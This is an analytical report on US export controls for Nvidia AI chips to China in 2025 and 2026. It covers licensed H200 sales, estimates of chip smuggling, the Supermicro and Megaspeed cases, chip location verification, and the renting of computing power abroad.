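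In July Beijing relented a little. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s if they gave their reasons, and that the total might stay below 200,000 (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, The Straits Times, 2026). The chips were for training models, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running them. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing aimed to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency.

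Beijing now let in some American chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserved the work of running models for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. This was almost the reverse of the 2023 US thresholds, which had allowed sales of chips for running models, such as the H20, and blocked chips for training.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that US licences allowed companies up to 100,000 each, though the committee's records later showed 150,000 for Tencent. Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance to stay off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips. With servers and cooling, 100,000 H200s would draw about 140 megawatts, and several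 companies were allowed roughly that many chips.

### The stockpile and the halt

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

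On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that in the quarter to October 25 the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. She also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

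At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 70,000 to 95,000 H200s. That fits the reports of 10,000 each for several companies, with some chips left over for Hong Kong. It doesn't fit a sale of 600,000, which would have brought in at least $15 billion. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Unless that estimate is wrong, Nvidia probably still owned most of them.

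There are at least two plausible reasons for the halt. With half a million chips unsold, Nvidia had little reason to ship more until Beijing opened the market. The politics in Washington had also changed. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before in a scandal that strengthened calls for a harder line on China, and Nvidia had set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Two days after Kress spoke, the Commerce Department still described the January rule as the basis for its licensing, so more H200 sales were still legally possible. In early December the defence bill before Congress included a measure on AI chip sales aimed at Nvidia's newer Blackwell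 generation, which BIS has never allowed into China.

### Does selling keep China dependent?

One argument for selling to China is that customers who use Nvidia's chips also write software for them, mostly with Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. Moving that software to Huawei's chips is slow and expensive, so companies tend to stay with Nvidia. If Nvidia leaves, the argument goes, Huawei gets those customers' money, their feedback and their engineers' help in fixing its software. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Kessler made a similar claim when Bureau of Industry and Security officials announced the January rule, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

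Chinese companies prefer Nvidia chips for training, and DeepSeek went back to them after failing to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Prices reflect the same preference. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. Low H200 sales therefore don't mean that customers had lost interest.

But the argument holds only if Beijing lets them remain dependent, and Beijing has refused to. It turned away most H20s in 2025 and most H200s in 2026, although accepting the chips would have made Chinese AI companies stronger in the short run. By reserving the H200 for training, it also got much of the benefit of American chips while steering most future demand towards Chinese ones. The companies' dependence is weak because Beijing limits how many American chips they can buy.

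Supporters of sales can reply that the H200 came too late to test the argument fairly. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already gone from 95% to zero, and a government that has seen its companies lose one supplier after another since 2019 has good reason not to trust a new offer. The reply has some merit, because the measures against Huawei hardened Beijing's attitude, and the on-and-off treatment of the H20 can't have helped. But if it is correct, it counts against selling now, because Washington can't restore Beijing's trust by issuing licences that the next administration, or the same one a few months later, might cancel.

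The other argument for allowing these sales, that Chinese revenue pays for American research, is weak for Nvidia. In the financial year to January 2025, when H20 sales were high, Nvidia earned $17 billion of its $130 billion revenue in China and Hong Kong. It spent $13 billion on research and development that year and made $73 billion in profit, so it could have lost every Chinese customer without cutting its research budget. The argument is stronger for toolmakers such as Lam Research, which get a much larger share of their revenue from China.

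### Scarce capacity and the compute gap

Opponents of the sales, including the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue that the exports use up scarce manufacturing capacity and narrow the US lead over China in computing power. The H200 competes with Nvidia's newer chips for closely related production lines at TSMC and for the same kinds of memory and packaging. If these limit how many chips Nvidia can supply, sales to Chinese companies such as Tencent leave fewer chips for American companies such as Microsoft.

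H200 sales to China would narrow the compute gap even if foundry capacity were unlimited. Suppose, for illustration, that American firms have 10 million H100-equivalents and Chinese firms have 2 million, a ratio of 5 to 1. If China then receives 879,000 H200s, the number BIS approved, and American firms lose nothing, the ratio falls to 3.5 to 1. If each of those chips would otherwise have gone to an American buyer, it falls to 3.2 to 1. Nearly all of the change comes from China's gain. The January rule's condition about foundry capacity would therefore do little to preserve the gap, even if Nvidia met it perfectly.

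The gap barely changed in practice. With 70,000 to 95,000 chips, the ratio in this example would still be about 4.8. That doesn't refute the opponents, who based their calculations on how many chips the policy permitted. US policy allowed China to buy close to 900,000 H200s, and Beijing accepted perhaps a tenth of them. Anyone worried about the gap can reasonably object to letting Beijing decide how many to use.

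The opponents have better evidence on capacity than they probably expected. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, contains two dies, each about the size of the H200's single die, and ChinaTalk rates it at about 2.5 H100s. The silicon in 600,000 H200s would have been enough for around 300,000 B200s, or 750,000 H100-equivalents, and the H200s also contain more than enough memory stacks for them. Some of the H200s may come from old stock, and Nvidia may yet sell them elsewhere. But as of November, neither American nor Chinese companies were benefiting from them, while buyers everywhere complained of shortages.

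Chinese companies have found another Nvidia chip that fits under the 2023 thresholds, a weaker graphics card called the RTX Pro 5500. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, at a combined list price above $35 billion. A card that isn't designed or marketed for data centres can avoid the licence requirement if its TPP is below 4,800. If each card were just under that limit, 3 million would amount to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as all the H200-class chips that BIS approved. Nvidia would still have to make the cards, and Beijing, which stopped orders for a similar one in 2025, would have to let them in.

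## Smuggled Nvidia chips

Up to 2025, Chinese buyers lawfully acquired about 460,000 H100-equivalents of computing power from Nvidia and AMD, and they may have acquired more from smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. All of these smuggled chips count as leaked supply because they were shipped without the required licences.

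Estimates vary widely because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers rely on a few criminal cases, a larger number of press investigations, and trade records that don't identify which shipments were smuggled.

### How the trade grew

The October 2022 rule created a market for smuggled Nvidia chips, and the October 2023 rule enlarged it by also restricting the A800 and H800. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers were still moving fairly few chips and predicted that larger operations would follow. The smallest recorded cases involve a college student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60.

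By the summer of 2024, dealers in China were openly advertising smuggled Nvidia chips, since selling them there isn't illegal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them, many of whom offered dozens of chips a month. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops selling the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

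Brokers handled bigger deals. One who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to check that the equipment was properly installed.

The H20 ban of April 2025 increased demand for smuggled chips again. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips reached China over the next three months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of them. The B200 was the most sought-after chip and was widely available.

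At this scale, smugglers need a front company outside China that can plausibly order thousands of servers, and suppliers that either believe the orders are legitimate or pretend to.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without licences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes Yih-Shyan Liaw as a co-founder and senior vice-president of an American server maker, Ruei-Tsang Chang as a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun as an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the company, which press reports identify as Supermicro. The company is not a defendant and says it is cooperating, according to Converge Digest.

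Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their final user, and had many of them repackaged and sent to China. They say the conspirators displayed thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and later reused some to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

The front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers were diverted, which would put the diverted total above $1.25 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 a chip. At that price, the $510 million of servers would have contained about 16,000 chips, shipped in about three weeks. The hurry may have been due to the AI Diffusion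 Rule, which was to take effect on May 15 and would have required licences for chip exports to much of Southeast Asia.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea doesn't establish that Liaw or Chang took part in a conspiracy, or how many servers reached China.

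On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse Shao of paying for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers, and of arranging the servers' shipment to China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, founded in 2023, provides cloud computing from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than Bloomberg's minimum figure.

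The gap doesn't show that any of those chips went to China. Some may have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites Nvidia didn't visit, and Megaspeed may have resold others lawfully. But a company with nothing to hide should be able to account for $1.7 billion of hardware. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, also found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

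The official investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) lists the dates given in a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records, and in June its agents inspected a site with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026.

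BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not say that they had diverted any, which the listing did not require. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says Apex has never diverted controlled chips. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

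The December charges against three tech executives appear to be the first official US allegation linking Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed isn't a defendant, and the charges remain unproven.

The US government relies on Nvidia to vet its customers.

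### How Epoch AI gets to 660,000

Smuggled chips are diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then sold to buyers in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from reports of diversion and once from reports of chips on sale in China, and combines the two estimates.

The diversion estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
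|---|---|---|
| Supermicro case | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed gap | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The number of H100-equivalents depends on which chips the servers held. The estimate for the Supermicro case assumes that half of the 80,000 chips were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and counts the other half as one H100 each. This gives 140,000 H100-equivalents (40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000).

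The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine tenths of the total, but neither is proven, so Epoch AI discounts both. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone there. It also assumes that about 80% of what reports and indictments allege is accurate.

It then allows for smuggling that nobody has reported. Its median assumption is that about 25% of diverted computing power has been reported. The full model draws many random values for each uncertain number, but using one middle value for each gives a similar result. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed gap and all of the smaller cases gives 191,000 H100-equivalents. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives 612,000. The full model's median is about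 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate has an enormous effect on the result:

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 40% | 383,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Little direct evidence supports the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on estimates that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its 90% range is also inconsistent, with an upper end of 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

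A detection rate of 25% implies that undetected smuggling is three times the known amount, or about 460,000 H100-equivalents. After the discounts, that is more than five further schemes the size of the Supermicro case. It's hard to believe that so many buyers on that scale went unnoticed, so the true rate for very large schemes may well be higher. But the Supermicro charges became public only in March 2026. Someone doing the same count in February would have found half as much alleged smuggling, and might have thought that a scheme that large could not have gone undetected.

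The Megaspeed gap matters almost as much, because the detection rate multiplies any error in the known cases by four. If none of the missing chips went to China, the estimate of 612,000 falls to about 435,000. If all did, it rises to about 790,000. The December charges also raise the possibility of double counting. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case as separate companies with separate suppliers. They may still be, but prosecutors now say the Supermicro defendants also obtained servers for Megaspeed.

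### Counting sellers instead

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI puts the number of sellers between 38 and 150, and annual sales per seller between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints on the model's logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and the rest go directly to their users. Dividing by 0.82 to include those gives a total of about 146,000 chips. The full model produces a higher estimate, because a few very large sellers can raise the total far above this figure.

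Fewer press reports from 2025 gave the number of sellers, so it is unclear whether the market grew or shrank. The model therefore uses a wider range for that year, 20 to 200 sellers. It also allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban, to account for Gate of the Era. For both years together, the median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate gives more weight to diversion, but its median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure because of how lopsided distributions average. Suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.2 million. Both have a median of 500,000. But averaging one draw from each gives nine possible results with a median of 750,000, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw reduces it.

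Averaging also narrows the range, but that is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. The methods overlap somewhat, because both rely on press investigations and five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the lower limit of 290,000 is less secure than it looks. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than "several hundred thousand, possibly well over a million".

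### Three estimates with a common origin

Two other estimates have ranges that overlap heavily with Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. Zakaria projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI based its resale estimate on the CNAS method, and it thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for feedback. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, the same error probably affects all three estimates. Only the diversion estimate is partly independent.

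Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree mainly about which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips is about a quarter higher than ChinaTalk's 378,000, but its total in H100-equivalents is almost 50% higher. ChinaTalk assumed that most of the chips smuggled in 2025 were H100s, while Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s or the newer B300s. The Financial Times' account of the grey market and the Supermicro charges both support Epoch AI's assumption.

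### Procurement records

Chinese universities and research institutes sometimes publish contracts that list restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined such contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Many were hidden inside larger orders and came from local resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. One institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for what the contract called a communications management platform. C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

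Some of the chips in these contracts may not have been smuggled. A reseller might have been selling existing stock of A100s or A800s that entered China before the rules covered them.

C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

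These amounts are tiny compared with the national estimates, and the researchers say they almost certainly understate the trade. They are more useful as evidence of who gets the chips. A laboratory with military connections may need only a few dozen, and the contracts suggest that such buyers can get them through ordinary purchasing departments. Such access would be a serious problem for a policy aimed at the Chinese military, even if total smuggling were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

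### The 1.5 gigawatts

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) makes a much larger claim, that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 or H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. A B200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts but does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. If all the chips were B200s, there would be about 700,000 of them, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The claim also covers most of 2026, so it could be consistent with a figure of 660,000 through 2025, but only if smuggling continued at a very high rate.

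SemiAnalysis, which published the article, bases the claim on comparing chip production with known data centres, and much of the data is private. The public part of its argument uses trade statistics, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Much of that mismatch has an innocent explanation, which Nanos and colleagues acknowledge. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. A ratio of 75 can also mean that Taiwan ships very few servers directly to China.

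The average price is better evidence. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must have contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be 220,000 chips, equivalent to 550,000 H100s if they were all B200s.

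Some of these servers could have contained H200s that BIS had licensed. But the January 2026 rule made approval easier only for exports from the United States, and Nvidia's licensed sales were too small to explain $11 billion. Smuggling is the most likely explanation for a large part of this trade, although the statistics can't show which chips the servers contained. The paper's description of the public data as "infallible" is too strong. The paper also suggests that re-exports from the United States are an even larger source, but its trade figures for Southeast Asia can't test that.

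### What smuggling costs the buyer

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware resells for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though individual deals vary. One seller charged about $103 million for servers that had cost $50 million, while another charged $230 million for servers that had cost $180 million.

A company with a fixed budget that paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled chips would get between half and two thirds as many. If its computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, that would put it seven to twelve months behind. The delay is significant, but a company that urgently needs chips might well pay the higher price. This estimate overstates the delay for most companies, which combine smuggled chips with lawful ones.

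Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and large clusters need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the run about every three hours, and nearly half came from the chips or their memory. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen repaired banned Nvidia chips, and that one could fix up to 500 a month. But these companies can't provide Nvidia's warranty or engineers.

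Smuggling is also a poor way to build very large clusters. A company buying 300 chips at a time would need more than 30 orders to get 10,000, and might have to combine different chip models. The largest American clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips. But DeepSeek used only 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for its best-known reasoning system. William's single order for the appliance maker was larger than that. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are right, Chinese buyers may have obtained enough chips from one scheme for several clusters of 10,000.

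### Who is supposed to catch it

BIS has few people for this work. CNAS pointed out in 2023 that the bureau had a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau's entire 2024 budget, which covered licensing and enforcement for all controlled goods, was about $191 million, one-thirteenth of what the front company in the Supermicro case allegedly spent on servers.

More inspectors would help only if they could tell a working server from a replica. BIS also depends on foreign governments for access to sites, as it did in Singapore, and it doesn't always use the powers it has. It can put a company on the Entity List without notice on the basis of risk, yet it took about two years from the start of the investigation to list Megaspeed. A public listing might have warned suspects in the criminal investigation, which the Justice Department had taken over. But Megaspeed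 could in principle have bought controlled goods from other suppliers during the 17 months after Nvidia cut it off.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement, set out in the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies with headquarters or parent companies in the US if they meet reporting conditions. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. This should disrupt existing smuggling routes. But C4ADS also traced shipments through Vietnam and India, which aren't on the list, and smugglers can change routes faster than BIS can add countries.

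In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Prosecutors say smugglers were moving the last of the $510 million of Supermicro servers that same month. By December 2026 Huang was instead telling senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably involved its "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reports.

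This is partly right, since Nvidia often sells to a server maker that sells to a cloud company that rents to someone else. But Nvidia was able to count 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia is better placed than BIS to notice when a customer has bought far more chips than it has installed, but it has a commercial reason not to look too closely.

### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify that advanced chips haven't been diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements by companies about where their chips are, and location signals from the chips.

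A server at a known location can check how far away a chip is without GPS. It sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive sooner than that.

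This would have been useful against the replicas in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server has no working chip to sign the message. A smuggler would have to copy the key from a real chip, which Nvidia could make very difficult. But a slow network can make a properly installed chip look too far away. A chip that never connects to the internet can't respond, so someone would have to inspect it. The signal also wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting the chip from abroad.

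Feasibility is the weakest objection to the proposed requirements, at least for recent chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America says Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates where its chips are, partly from network delays.

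A better objection is that foreign customers may not trust chips with a location check. Nvidia has said it won't build back doors or remote shut-off switches into its chips. The bill's location check is neither, but customers may not believe that. Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking features in the H20 before it discouraged companies from buying the chip. A mandatory check could give other governments a reason to prefer Chinese chips. But buyers in places like Malaysia may now face a licence requirement that stops or delays the sale, so a reliable location check could make it easier for them to buy.

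Others think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, though Rehman has no legal background. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose the method, and periodic inspections alone could satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that smugglers can prepare for an inspection if they know when it's coming. The Supermicro allegations strongly support this point. Inspectors who arrived without warning and switched on a random sample of servers would have been much harder to deceive.

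Rehman also criticises the deadline, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The Chip Security Act is now in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the deadline survives and the president signs the bill this month, exporters might not have to verify locations until December 2027. As written in March, the requirement would apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad after it took effect, so it would do little about the several hundred thousand that smugglers have probably already delivered.

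## Chips rented abroad and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully use Nvidia's newest chips without smuggling them, by renting them from a company that kept them in Malaysia, Japan or the United States. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

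### Why a rental was not an export

A company that rents chips logs in to a data centre over a network, uploads its software and data, runs the software on the chips and downloads the results. The chips stay in the data centre and belong to someone else.

US export law applies when someone sends goods, software or technical information abroad, or from one foreign country to another, but renting out computing time is a service. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS let foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it.

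BIS did not change this position when it wrote the AI chip controls of October 2022. A year later it began requiring licences for chips going to Chinese companies' offices in other countries, which made the gap more obvious. ByteDance's Singapore office needed a licence to import even one H100, but it could rent 10,000 of them from another company in Singapore without one. Because the rules permitted this, rented computing counts as a carve-out, not leaked supply.

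### Who rented what

The largest known arrangement appears to be a cluster for ByteDance with the American company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ByteDance has also worked with Nvidia through a smaller company, Aolani Cloud, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that ChinaTalk cites. Alibaba and Tencent have their own projects in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in the region to train their latest language models.

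In December 2025, a Japanese cloud company agreed to rent Tencent 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, for $1.2 billion. BIS has never allowed that generation of chip into China.

The price works out to $80,000 a chip, which is probably about what a smuggled one would have cost. If a server with eight B200s normally sells for $400,000 and smugglers charge 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, each chip costs $75,000 to $100,000. The buyer still has to pay for electricity and find someone to do repairs. Tencent must give its chips back eventually, but a company that could get a contract like this had little reason to deal with smugglers.

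Carnegie expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Contracts that long are close to ownership in practice, since an AI chip may well be obsolete by the time they end. Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, though it is unclear how many got it.

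### Estimating a total that nobody publishes

ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual projects. It gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes, which was wide for Johor and narrow for sites with a public chip count, such as the one used by INF Tech, a smaller Chinese company. It added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. A simulation across these ranges gave a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

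The estimate depends most on Johor. Every 100,000 Blackwell-generation chips there would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the median. The multiplier also matters because it scales up any error in the figures for known projects. ChinaTalk is least sure about "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It has heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for computing power, but it doesn't know how many of these companies agreed.

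*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip suppliers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million. Removing the chips that leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the remaining buyers lowers the figure to 9 million. China could be renting that many only if no other customer rented any, so the figure is not much use as an estimate.

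King's lower bound of 670,000 comes from rentals that journalists and researchers have reported, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher, and its allowance for undiscovered rentals could explain much of the difference. The two estimates rely on many of the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Cloud companies could settle the question but haven't. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none gave a figure. King knows of no provider that gives the US government this figure either.

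ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. This seems wrong, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the same building. The delay, about 45 milliseconds from Beijing to Johor and back, matters only when engineers upload data or collect results. Carnegie's report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia is also evidence against ChinaTalk's view. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad, which a reader raised in reply to ChinaTalk, are a more plausible obstacle.

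### The attempts before November 2026

The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, tackled the problem mainly by limiting how many chips each country could import. Most countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, would have had a cap of 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That equals 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A country could have doubled its cap by aligning its controls with America's, and cloud companies that the US government had vetted could have built beyond it.

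The rule also directly restricted renting in some cases. For certain shipments to a group of 18 trusted economies, the recipient had to certify that it would not pass the chips outside the group or, according to JD Supra, give access to them outside the group through a cloud service. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule after protests from industry and allied governments. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of it was to take effect, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The replacement took eighteen months, during which Tencent signed its Japanese contract.

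Dropping the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign offices, which the rule had incorporated, still applied. On May 31, 2026 BIS confirmed that it remained fully in force, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* report. The guidance made it harder for a Chinese company to buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but did not restrict renting them.

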